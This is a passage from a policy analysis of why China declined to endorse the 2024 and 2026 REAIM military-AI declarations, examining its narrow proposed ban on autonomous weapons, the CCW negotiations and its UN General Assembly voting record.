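| Human responsibility | Endorsers "will work to ensure" that humans stay responsible and accountable (6) | Responsibility "can never be transferred to machines"; human judgement and control over the use of force (9) | States and people, not machines, bear responsibility; software supports human judgement and does not replace it (10, 12) |
| Law | International law in general (17) | UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, "as applicable" (7) | Applicable international law, including humanitarian and human rights law (8) |
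| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear use (5) | Nothing |
| Testing and legal review | A warning against adopting AI without enough testing (8); nothing on legal review | More discussion of rigorous testing (10); encouragement to develop legal reviews (11) | Testing as part of doctrine and procurement (15); legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons (16) |
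| Information sharing | Good practices and lessons learned (14) | The same, plus confidence-building measures (11) | Voluntary sharing of policies and review methods; possible visits and crisis contacts (23) |
| Other initiatives named | None | The US-led Political Declaration, the CCW talks and several UN bodies (19) | Two UN resolutions on military AI, a UN report, the CCW talks and an expert commission (3, 4) |
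| Developing countries | Exchanges that let them benefit from AI (15) | Capacity-building, so that they can take part in governance (15) | Capacity-building and technology cooperation, "recognizing existing asymmetries" (24) |

The documents did not become stricter on every point. The Seoul document called for human control over nuclear decisions and for "human judgement and control over the use of force". The 2026 declaration contains neither phrase. Its paragraph 12 states that the degree of human involvement should suit the situation, taking account of factors such as the operator's training and fatigue.

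China's stated position that weapon systems must always remain under human control is stricter than the 2026 declaration on this point. China could have declined to sign because it found the text too weak. According to Geopolitechs, Jin Liang did complain in *Beijing Daily* that general principles would not deal with autonomous weapons, but no Chinese official has publicly made that complaint about the declaration.

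### What an army would do differently

If an artillery brigade received software that ranks possible targets, a government following the Call to Action would teach the officers what the software cannot do and try to keep a person accountable for each decision.

A government following the 2026 declaration would do more than one following the 2023 text. Its lawyers would check that a brigade could lawfully use an AI system. Its engineers would test the software for its intended tasks and keep records from design to retirement. If shells then hit the wrong building, investigators would have an audit trail and a procedure for reporting the incident. The defence ministry might also appoint a national focal point to coordinate this work across government and deal with foreign counterparts. The declaration suggests the title "Chief Responsible AI Officer" for this role.

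Only paragraph 23 involves other governments. In it, the endorsers propose to share how their lawyers review weapons, but not the lawyers' conclusions about particular weapons. They also propose to consider crisis communications and visits to "facilities or centres of excellence".

The declaration's wording is firmest on measures that states can carry out in secret. States should "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails, but they need only "encourage" the appointment of a focal point and are only "considering" crisis arrangements. Every measure in paragraph 23 is "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". The declaration limits the sharing of policies and methods to cases "where consistent with national security" and visits to cases "where feasible and consistent with national security". A state could refuse every exchange on those grounds and still claim to be following the declaration.

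Several of the internal measures match what China already accepts. Article 36 obliges it to review new weapons. In Seoul in 2024, its officials recommended training, and in their 2025 submission to the UN they recommended risk-based testing. Audit trails and a focal point go further than the five principles Li presented but don't conflict with them.

It is less clear whether sharing review methods goes beyond what China had already accepted. Li promised that China would keep its policies transparent, and a method for reviewing weapons is arguably part of a policy. China has objected to uniform standards of transparency, at least for nuclear weapons, but the qualifiers in paragraph 23 largely meet that objection. Visits to facilities would go well beyond the five principles, though a state could avoid them more easily than the other measures.

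In other respects China has asked for more than the endorsers did. Its 2021 position paper called for people to be able to stop a weapon system at any time and for states to restrain their own research. The 2026 declaration contains neither request.

Just Security's article after the summit, *Artificial Urgency*, called the new document "more prescriptive" than the Blueprint. It linked the absence of China, Russia, Israel and the United States to the move towards detailed measures, though it acknowledged that no state had officially explained its decision. Yasmin Afina similarly told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about more concrete policies. But China had also refused the Blueprint, which Vestner and Cleobury described in Just Security as "light on how to operationalize" its recommendations. Discomfort with detailed measures may have added to China's reluctance in 2026, but it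 is a poor explanation for its earlier refusal in Seoul.

### What became easier for China after Seoul

The 2026 declaration omits three passages of the Blueprint that might have troubled Beijing. The first is the sentence on nuclear weapons, which is the reported reason for China's refusal in Seoul. The second is the reference to the US-led Political Declaration. The third is the call for controls to keep military AI away from "irresponsible actors". The nearest passage to that call in the new text, paragraph 17, is about protecting data from tampering, including by terrorist groups.

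The drafters may not have made these changes for China's sake. RSIS's researchers find the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. They are comparing the declaration with a much stronger proposal, a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That proposal came from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Dutch government launched at the Hague summit, according to HCSS (2026), the Dutch research centre that runs the commission's secretariat. RSIS's reasoning explains why governments ignored the proposal, but it explains less well why the declaration omits the milder sentence in the Blueprint, which the United States had endorsed and Britain had helped launch as a summit co-host.

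References to the UN became more prominent in 2026. The endorsers note two General Assembly resolutions on military AI and the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). They draw particular attention to the submissions from individual states annexed to the report, including China's. In paragraph 2, they describe REAIM as a place to develop ideas that "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives".

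China endorsed the Call to Action, which does not mention the United Nations, and declined the two REAIM documents that do. If Beijing's main concern had been that summit documents acknowledge the UN's role, the opposite choices would have been more likely.

The phrase about "existing asymmetries" also reflects a concern China shares. The Secretary-General's summary lists "deepening technological asymmetries between States" among the worries governments raised. The remedy in paragraph 24 is training, regional centres and technology cooperation for countries that are behind. China's first principle requires restraint from countries that are ahead, but the declaration does not single them out. Jin's complaint that the declaration has no mechanism to offset the advantages of early developers is therefore fair, although the Call to Action had none either.

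The 2026 declaration also dropped some passages in the Seoul Blueprint that suited China. The Blueprint listed an arms race among the dangers of military AI, stressed that work on responsible AI should not "hamper" research and development, and acknowledged that states have "varying security concerns". China (2022) had made similar points in a working paper for the CCW talks, asking for a balance between "legitimate defense development" and humanitarian concerns, and for respect for every country's security needs. Without equivalent passages, the declaration offers China less reassurance than the Blueprint did on Jin's point about room to develop military AI. But China did not endorse the Blueprint either, which suggests that this reassurance did not matter very much to Beijing.

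### Human rights law

The Call to Action commits endorsers to international law without naming any branch of it. Both later documents name international humanitarian law and international human rights law. Of these two branches, China's own principles include only international humanitarian law.

The same strike can be lawful under humanitarian law but unlawful under human rights law. Under humanitarian law, soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters, even those who pose no immediate threat. Human rights law normally allows lethal force only where strictly necessary to protect life, though states disagree about how far it applies in war.

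Human rights law also matters away from the battlefield. Paragraph 8 of the 2026 declaration refers to the whole life cycle of a military AI system, which starts with its design. The risks in the UN Secretary-General's summary include privacy concerns about the personal data that developers use to train AI models. Long before any fighting, a critic could use paragraph 8 to ask how a government had collected the faces or telephone records in its training data.

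The 2026 declaration's reference to human rights law goes further than China's stated position without contradicting it. In its 2022 paper, China called for weapons to comply with humanitarian law "and other applicable international law", which doesn't name human rights law but doesn't exclude it either. The 2026 declaration also refers to "applicable" law, so a government that thinks human rights law does not govern a particular military activity can say so and still endorse the text.

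The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), resolution 79/239, affirms in its first operative paragraph that human rights law applies to the matters it governs throughout the life of a military AI system. The resolution does not mention REAIM, the Blueprint or the Political Declaration, and it does not list audit trails and focal points. A state that accepted the resolution but refused the A Coruña declaration probably objected to something other than the mention of human rights law. China's votes in the Assembly are therefore better evidence of whether that mention was an obstacle than its refusal to sign in Spain.

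### Endorsing the Blueprint by reference

To endorse the 2026 declaration, China would have had to say something favourable about the Blueprint, which it had declined. In paragraph 7, the endorsers say they are "building on" both earlier REAIM documents and are "convinced that the time has come" to put those documents' principles into practice. In paragraph 26, they agree to "raise awareness" among their own industries of the approaches and principles in all three documents.

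Endorsing the 2026 text would therefore have raised the awkward question of whether China, having refused the Blueprint in 2024, would now promote it to the companies that build its weapons. Spain, the host, did not account for this difficulty when describing the summit. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026* gives the aim as turning "previously agreed principles" into measures, although China had not agreed to the 2024 principles. Elsewhere the ministry presented the Call to Action and the Blueprint together as the groundwork for "moving from principles to implementation".

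The Blueprint includes the sentence on human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. A cautious official in Beijing might have worried that if China signed the 2026 declaration, other governments would treat this as belated acceptance of that sentence.

Two other documents also connect the declaration to nuclear weapons, though less directly. The Global Commission's report, which the endorsers "take note of" in paragraph 4, includes the proposal for a binding nuclear agreement. Denise Garcia, one of the commission's representatives, called at the summit for states to outlaw the use of AI in decisions about deploying nuclear weapons, Ermert reported. The Secretary-General's report, which the endorsers note in paragraph 3, repeats the Seoul formula and attributes it to "certain nuclear-weapon States". These references should not have been much of an obstacle,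 because in UN practice "take note of" implies neither approval nor disapproval, while "building on" and "convinced" express more support.

The endorsement procedure made the problem worse. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published only the names of the states that endorsed the 2026 declaration, with no reservations noted. China could have issued a separate statement about the Blueprint, but the list would not have shown it. In the General Assembly, by contrast, states can vote separately on a paragraph they dislike, as India did on military AI.

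There were good legal arguments for China to sign despite this objection. Raising awareness of a principle is not the same as adopting it. The Blueprint also lists six points on responsible AI in paragraph 9, including compliance with law, human accountability and reliable systems, and the nuclear sentence is in a different part of the document. China could have said that the "principles" it was promoting were those six points, which are close to its own.

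The argument from reference also applies only to states that had declined the Blueprint. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents, so paragraphs 7 and 26 would not have embarrassed it, yet it still refused to sign the 2026 declaration. The reference may still have mattered to China, but the US refusal shows that a powerful state could decline for other reasons.

A related obstacle is that endorsing the 2026 text means also endorsing REAIM itself. In paragraph 5 the states praise the "distinct added value" of the series, and in paragraph 28 they call on future hosts to continue its work with industry. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, instead asked UN delegates for a "consensus-based governance framework with universal participation", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).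 REAIM does not meet that standard, because states can adopt a document without consensus and the hosts in Seoul did not invite Russia. The Hague summit did not meet it either, yet China committed itself in the Call to Action to "continuing the global dialogue" that the summit had begun.

### What the drafting record leaves open

Before the summit, Vestner and Cleobury reported that ministers would finalise the outcome document on the second day. That suggests governments could still have sought changes in A Coruña. No known published draft, list of amendments or participant's account shows whether China asked for any changes, or which ones.

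An account of the drafting could show how much the wording mattered to China's decision not to sign. If China asked the hosts to delete the references to the Blueprint and they refused, the wording would be a strong explanation. If the hosts removed the nuclear sentence to gain China's endorsement and it still declined, the wording would look much less important. China may also have stayed out of the drafting altogether, which would suggest that it had decided not to endorse before it saw the final text.

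### How far the wording can explain the refusal

A single clause can explain why China endorsed the 2023 text but not the 2024 or 2026 texts only if it was missing in 2023 and present in both later years. That rules out the nuclear sentence and the mention of the Political Declaration, which appeared only in the 2024 Blueprint, as well as audit trails and the national focal point, which were new in 2026.

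Human rights law, legal reviews and confidence-building measures fit the pattern. Legal reviews are a weak explanation for China's refusal, since China already has a treaty obligation to assess new weapons. Confidence-building measures are not much better, because they are voluntary and Chinese scholars such as Xiao Qian recommend them. Human rights law is the most plausible of the three, but no Chinese official or published account of the summits has given it as the reason.

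China may instead have had a different objection each time. It could have refused the Blueprint over nuclear weapons and then refused the 2026 declaration because endorsing it meant promoting the Blueprint. This explanation fits the texts well and does not require a change in Chinese policy. But it is inferred from only three decisions, and several other explanations would fit them equally well.

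China could have signed despite these clauses. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, endorsed the 2026 declaration even though it included the human rights clause and the references to the Blueprint. If China had wanted to join, it could have relied on the qualifiers and published its own interpretation of the rest. The wording gave Beijing respectable reasons to decline, but they were probably decisive only because Beijing saw little to gain from signing.

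## Whether China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would cover any real weapon

In Geneva, China has proposed a treaty banning some autonomous weapons. None of the REAIM documents contains such a ban. But as China has described these weapons since 2018, the treaty would cover very few, perhaps none. Its scope affects whether the proposal can explain China's refusal to sign the A Coruña declaration, which a government seeking a ban might well consider too weak.

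### From a general warning to a narrow ban

China's first proposal was broader. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), which it presented to the CCW's review conference that December, China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, modeled on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) still treats the laser protocol as a success because states banned the lasers before armies used them widely.

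The reasons China gave in 2016 applied to autonomous weapons in general. It doubted that they could tell soldiers from civilians, and said they could not weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, as the rule of proportionality requires. It also expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable. China thought national legal reviews of new weapons would help but were not enough, because they differ from state to state and are not binding. It also wanted a strict definition of the human role and considered phrases such as "meaningful human control" too vague.

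China's next paper, in April 2018, was much more cautious. As Kania noted, China no longer backed a protocol and asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". It also described lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics, which became the basis of its later proposal. A few days afterwards, its delegation proposed the ban that Kania criticised. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), the delegation confirmed to campaigners that the ban would cover the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which then added China to its list of 26 states in favour of a ban.

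Even this limited position set China apart from the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new law at the same meeting, as did Israel.

A ban on use but not development also had a precedent. The laser protocol prohibits states from using blinding lasers or transferring them to others, but it does not prohibit developing or producing them. Such a ban is weak because an army with a stock of the weapon can start using it as soon as its government decides to ignore the rule.

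China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It again cited the laser protocol as an example to follow. In 2018, China's delegation had said that the ban would cover only the weapons' use, but the 2022 paper referred to prohibiting the weapons themselves and did not mention that limit. China may have dropped the limit, or it may have thought the reference to the laser protocol implied it.

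### The five characteristics

China listed these characteristics of an unacceptable weapon in 2022, in nearly the same words as in 2018:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon has a large enough charge, and the means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
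4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. **Evolution.** It learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China wrote that weapons with all five characteristics are clearly "anti-human" and that states could work towards a legal instrument to prohibit them. It encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it accepted that those two were not yet precisely defined.

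Under China's proposal, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but is "always under human control". China took this to mean that people can use it in a reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the basic principles of humanitarian law: distinction between soldiers and civilians, proportionality, and precautions to spare civilians. For these weapons, China recommended training, restraint in research and stricter rules for riskier systems, but countries would choose their measures "based on their own national situation".

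This nearly reverses China's 2016 position. China wanted a treaty then partly because national reviews varied and were not binding. Six years later, it was willing to leave all acceptable weapons to national rules, which also vary.

### A loitering munition under the five tests

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into the target. Suppose an army sends one to search a stretch of coast for enemy air-defence radars. The munition compares the signals it picks up with a stored library and attacks when it finds a match, without human approval. An operator can follow the flight and call off the attack until the last few seconds.

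The munition chooses its own target and attacks without human approval, which is what most people mean by an autonomous weapon, but it has only one of the five characteristics. It is lethal. However, a person keeps some control during the mission and can stop it, it looks only for radars, and its software does not change in flight.

Without an abort function, nobody could stop the munition after launch, so it would have the third characteristic. Whether it would have the second depends on when the "task" begins. If the task begins after launch, no human has control at any point during it. If it includes the planning, the officer who chose the coast and the type of target had some control, as would anyone who aims a weapon. The munition would still attack only radars and would still not learn, so it would have two or three of the five characteristics.

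The table adds a cruder version that attacks anything it detects, and an old-fashioned anti-personnel landmine with no mechanism for switching itself off.

| Characteristic | Munition with abort function | Munition without it | No abort, attacks anything | Old landmine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control throughout | No | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
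| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | No | No |
| Total out of five | 1 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |

No weapon known to be in service fits China's description of an autonomous weapon, so a ban would not require any army to give anything up. A landmine, which few people would call an autonomous weapon, comes closer to the description than a munition that hunts for radars does. To build a weapon that meets all five tests, an army would have to take a version of that munition that attacks anything and give it software that keeps learning until it can do things its makers had not foreseen. It is hard to see why a commander would want such a weapon, since it could attack the troops who launched it and they could not stop it.

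The fourth characteristic, that the weapon kills regardless of target, further weakens the ban because humanitarian law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Using any weapon that met all five tests would therefore already be unlawful. China's ban could add something only by stating the rule more clearly or by also prohibiting development, but China's delegation ruled out a ban on development in 2018.

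The munition without an abort function also fits neither of China's categories. It lacks at least two of the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, but it is not acceptable either, because people cannot suspend it at any time. China proposed a legal ban on unacceptable weapons and national rules for acceptable ones, but nothing for weapons in between, which include many of the hardest cases. For example, an enemy can jam the radio link to a munition that has an abort function, so that nobody can stop it for the rest of its flight.

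### Whether the list is open

China wrote that the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon "should include but not limited to" the five, which could mean that states may add more. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, each addition makes the ban narrower.

The phrase could also mean that the five characteristics are examples and that a weapon may be unacceptable without having them all. Elsewhere in the paper, China called weapons with all five clearly dangerous, which does not rule out a ban on weapons with four. But one characteristic cannot be enough, since a ban based on lethality alone would cover rifles, and China pointed out that the CCW is not meant to prohibit all conventional weapons.

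A more sensible version would ban any lethal weapon with at least one of the other four characteristics, which would affect weapons armies might want. It would ban the munition without an abort function, because nobody can stop it, but allow the version with one. It would also ban a lethal weapon that kept learning in unexpected ways, even if it had an off switch.

China's delegates rejected that reading when the expert group discussed the proposal in July 2022. They insisted that the five features "cannot be singled out and must be taken together", as Acheson (2022) put it in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*. Acheson was reporting for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which favours a treaty, but the account agrees with China's paper, which suggested a legal instrument only for weapons with all five features.

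China proposed the wording for discussion, not as a draft treaty, and said its two categories should not hamper further talks on the definition. It could therefore accept a broader list without contradicting the paper, though it would have to abandon what its delegates said about the paper.

### Where European states and the Red Cross draw the line

In a 2022 *Working paper* for the same session, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden also proposed to ban some weapons and regulate the rest. Under the ban, states would promise not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command".

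This ban would also cover few real weapons. An officer who launches a munition belongs to a chain of command, and a weapon is seldom "completely" outside human control if someone has chosen where to send it. The ban would probably not cover even the version without an abort function, because the seven states wanted people to be able to deactivate a weapon when necessary "unless technically not feasible". China is stricter on this point, since it requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

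The two proposals differ mainly in how they treat weapons that escape the ban. Under the European proposal, the army with the loitering munition would have to review its legality, test whether it behaves predictably, and limit the type of target, the area and the length of the mission. A human would have to approve any substantial change to the mission. That condition would rule out a munition that learned on its own to attack a new kind of target, even if it had an off switch. Under China's proposal, the army's loitering munition would have only two of the five characteristics, and each country would decide for itself what to do about it.

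China spoke of a legal instrument, while the European states wrote of a "normative and operational framework" in which states would make commitments of uncertain legal force. Unlike China's proposed treaty, which would cover weapons that hardly anyone wants, the European framework would set common rules for weapons that armies are buying.

The Red Cross would ban much more than either. Since 2021 it has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, it would limit the targets, where and for how long the weapons operate, and the situations in which armies use them, and it would require that people be able to supervise them and intervene in time. Under these rules, a munition that searches for radars could be lawful if an operator can call it off, but the same munition would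 be illegal if its software searched for soldiers, even if an operator could call it off.

China's five characteristics do not distinguish between weapons that target people and weapons that target equipment. In its 2022 paper, China did ask the expert group to distinguish between "anti-equipment" and "anti-personnel" autonomous weapons, but it has so far offered this distinction only as a way to make the discussion more precise. China could also use it to propose a ban with more substance.

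### China's defence of a narrow definition

China gave three main reasons in 2022 for keeping the definition narrow. One was that much of the technology in autonomous weapons also has civilian uses, so a broader discussion would affect more interests and make agreement less likely. This is a reasonable argument in a body that decides by consensus.

China also argued that autonomy is not dangerous in itself. A drone that flies and takes photographs without a pilot may be highly autonomous, but it kills no one. Even in an armed system, software may handle only one step between observing a target and attacking it. A general ban on autonomy would therefore prohibit many harmless systems, and China thinks this could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

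The remaining reason concerns lethality. China thought that discussing non-lethal systems would take the talks away from the CCW's purpose.

The argument about lethality is the weakest, because China's favourite precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states banned because they cause permanent blindness, not because they kill. An autonomous laser that could blind people but not kill them would not meet China's first criterion, so the proposed ban would not cover it. Canada asked in July 2022 whether the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. China replied that it saw no problem, because the five features belong together. As Acheson reports it, the reply does not answer Canada's question, because if a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would not cover non-lethal weapons.

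China is right that some autonomy is harmless, but its proposed ban could be broader and still allow it. The European states and the Red Cross would not ban a reconnaissance drone either. Acheson reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told the July 2022 session that the proposals before it broadly shared a focus on weapons that select and attack targets autonomously. A definition with that focus would exclude reconnaissance drones and include loitering munitions, which states could then regulate without banning them.

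Kania, who criticised the same five characteristics in 2018, thought that banning weapons that have them could be largely symbolic and could make other weapons seem legitimate. For example, a company could correctly say that a drone that chooses its own targets fell outside the internationally agreed ban. This risk is real, but critics could respond by citing China's demand that acceptable weapons remain under human control.

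The practical argument for a narrow ban, that military powers should find it easier to accept, is harder to judge. At the session where China presented its five features, the Russian delegation still denied that autonomous weapons needed any new rules. Perhaps no ban would have satisfied Moscow, in which case narrowing the definition greatly weakened the ban without gaining anything.

### What China said in 2025

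Since 2024 the expert group has worked on a set of possible treaty provisions called the "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised from session to session. Under the group's 2023 mandate, states told it to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could therefore draft possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

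Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes delegates debating in September 2025 how to characterise the weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means. China called similar phrases vague in 2016 and favoured a definition instead. After nine years, the talks had still not produced one, and China's own requirement that weapons be "always under human control" is no more precise.

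On the last day of that session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists Pakistan and six of the seven European states behind the 2022 proposal, but not China. The seventh European state, the Netherlands, was chairing the talks.

In April 2018, France rejected negotiations on new law, while China said it wanted to conclude a ban. By September 2025, France had signed on with the states that said they were ready to start negotiating, but China had not.

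In October 2025 China still supported a treaty in principle. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it supports negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but it first wanted consensus on what characterises these weapons and which of them the rules should cover. It called the CCW the most appropriate forum and welcomed the group's progress.

The condition is reasonable up to a point, since states cannot ban a weapon they have not described. But treaty negotiators usually settle definitions during the negotiations, and the 42 states thought the draft was already good enough to begin. Requiring consensus on a definition first also lets any government that opposes a treaty delay it by disputing the definition, because the conditions are not mature until that dispute ends. China could cause that delay itself, or it could let Russia do so and remain on record as a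 supporter.

The *Working paper* (2025) that China submitted to the CCW a month later says even less about a ban, mentioning neither the five characteristics nor a binding instrument. In it, China supported the expert group's discussions, hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible" and asked for a balance between military security and humanitarian concerns. The omission does not show that China had withdrawn its earlier proposal, since the paper covers the whole convention and has more in it about clearing landmines than about AI. But the review conference was only a year away, and the paper was an obvious opportunity to ask for a ban if China was eager for one.

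### The expert group's report and the November 2026 decision

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, completing its work, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's later remarks to delegates preparing the review conference. China could have blocked the report but did not. It also helped pay for delegates from states outside the convention to attend a session that year (United Nations, 2026). These are signs that China wanted the talks to continue, though they do not show what it wanted from them.

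By then more than 70 states supported the draft as a basis for negotiations. The ICRC wanted the conference to approve talks on a binding instrument in 2027. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group's last session, praised the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations. China had recommended the same structure in 2022, so it had no obvious reason to object to that structure, whatever it thought of the details.

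In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the conference, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with the draft protocol ready by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty.

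The conference opened on 16 November. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but any of the 128 parties could block it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the text became weaker. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were still considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

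States therefore agreed to spend two years developing an instrument by consensus, and left open whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In the same report, activists accuse military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

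Most of the reporting from Geneva is about Russia and the United States. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), also lists Israel among the big arms producers that oppose binding rules. Reuters, Løvold and the Associated Press do not name China as either an opponent or a supporter. The French agency AFP, in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), refers more loosely to reluctant countries "that have the technology, including the United States and Russia". That could include China, but AFP does not say so.

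Before the conference, China declared conditional support for binding rules, so it was not an open opponent like Russia and the United States. It was not pressing for such rules either. It had not joined the 42 states in 2025, it was not one of the seven that proposed a protocol, and it wanted agreement on definitions before negotiations. China accepted the conference's final decision, but every party had to, so this is weak evidence of what it argued for in the closed sessions. Once Russia had objected, a state with similar doubts could stay quiet and get the same result.

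The outcome suits China's stated position fairly well because states will work on the content first and decide on the legal form later, in the forum China prefers and under a rule that lets it veto the result. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the next two years should clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. China will then have to decide whether a loitering munition that nobody can call off belongs among the forbidden weapons, a question its 2022 paper does not settle.

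## Whether China backs UN action on military AI when there is a vote

In 2025 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted on three resolutions about AI and weapons. China voted for the one on military AI in general. It abstained on the other two, about autonomous weapons and, as RSIS (2026) notes, AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against all three, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

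China therefore backs UN action on military AI more than the other two powers do. Although it supported talks on the subject, it did not back a resolution that anticipated treaty negotiations.

### The voting record

The full Assembly votes again, usually in December, on each draft that the First Committee passes, and the totals differ between the two votes partly because some delegations miss one of them. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

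| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (78/241) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (79/62) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Unconfirmed | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (80/57) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Military AI, 2024 (79/239) | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | Unconfirmed | For | Against |
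| Military AI, 2025 (80/58) | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | For | Against | Against |

*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (Stop Killer Robots, 2024) gives the committee total for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, and *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) gives the Assembly total. China's votes that year are unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether its 2025 abstention on autonomous weapons was a change from 2024.

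China voted for the 2025 military AI resolution in the First Committee, according to the country-by-country record in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The UN's summary of the full Assembly vote lists only the states that voted against or abstained, and China is not among them.

In 2025, China was the only permanent member of the Security Council to abstain in the full General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons. Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also abstained. The Assembly voted on the subject again in autumn 2026, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That total is close to those of earlier years and does not indicate how China voted.

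### A resolution from REAIM's founders

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, sponsored both military AI resolutions. China voted for their text in November 2025, three months before the A Coruña summit. This is some evidence against the idea that China disliked REAIM because of the governments behind it.

China also voted for the parts that other governments disliked. The First Committee voted separately on seven of the operative paragraphs (those in which the Assembly affirms, requests or decides something), and China supported all seven. The table lists five of them, with objections taken from the automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

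| Operative paragraph | What critics objected to | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It applies human rights law to military AI (Russia) | 144–1–12 |
| 4 | It promotes summits that exclude some states, above all REAIM (Russia) | 149–0–7 |
| 7 | It gives companies and civil society a role (Russia) and refers to "responsible application" (Iran) | 144–3–9 |
| 8 | It refers to "responsible application" (Iran) | 147–3–4 |
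| 9 | It sets up talks that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold at no extra cost (Russia) | 148–3–6 |

China's vote on paragraph 1 makes human rights law an unlikely reason for its refusal to sign in A Coruña. Three months earlier, China voted for the paragraph, which applies this law to military AI, while India, which does have a declared objection, abstained. The A Coruña declaration's reference to "applicable" human rights law is milder than the paragraph's.

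China's votes for paragraphs 7 and 8 weaken Jin Liang's argument in *Beijing Daily* that China had doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use". Iran had the same doubts and voted against both paragraphs.

The vote on paragraph 4 is the most direct evidence of China's view of REAIM itself. Russia abstained on both this paragraph and the preamble's fifteenth, complaining that they promoted the summits. China voted for paragraph 4 and was not among the ten states that abstained on the preamble paragraph, which nobody opposed. If Russia described the text correctly, China does not object to the UN promoting REAIM.

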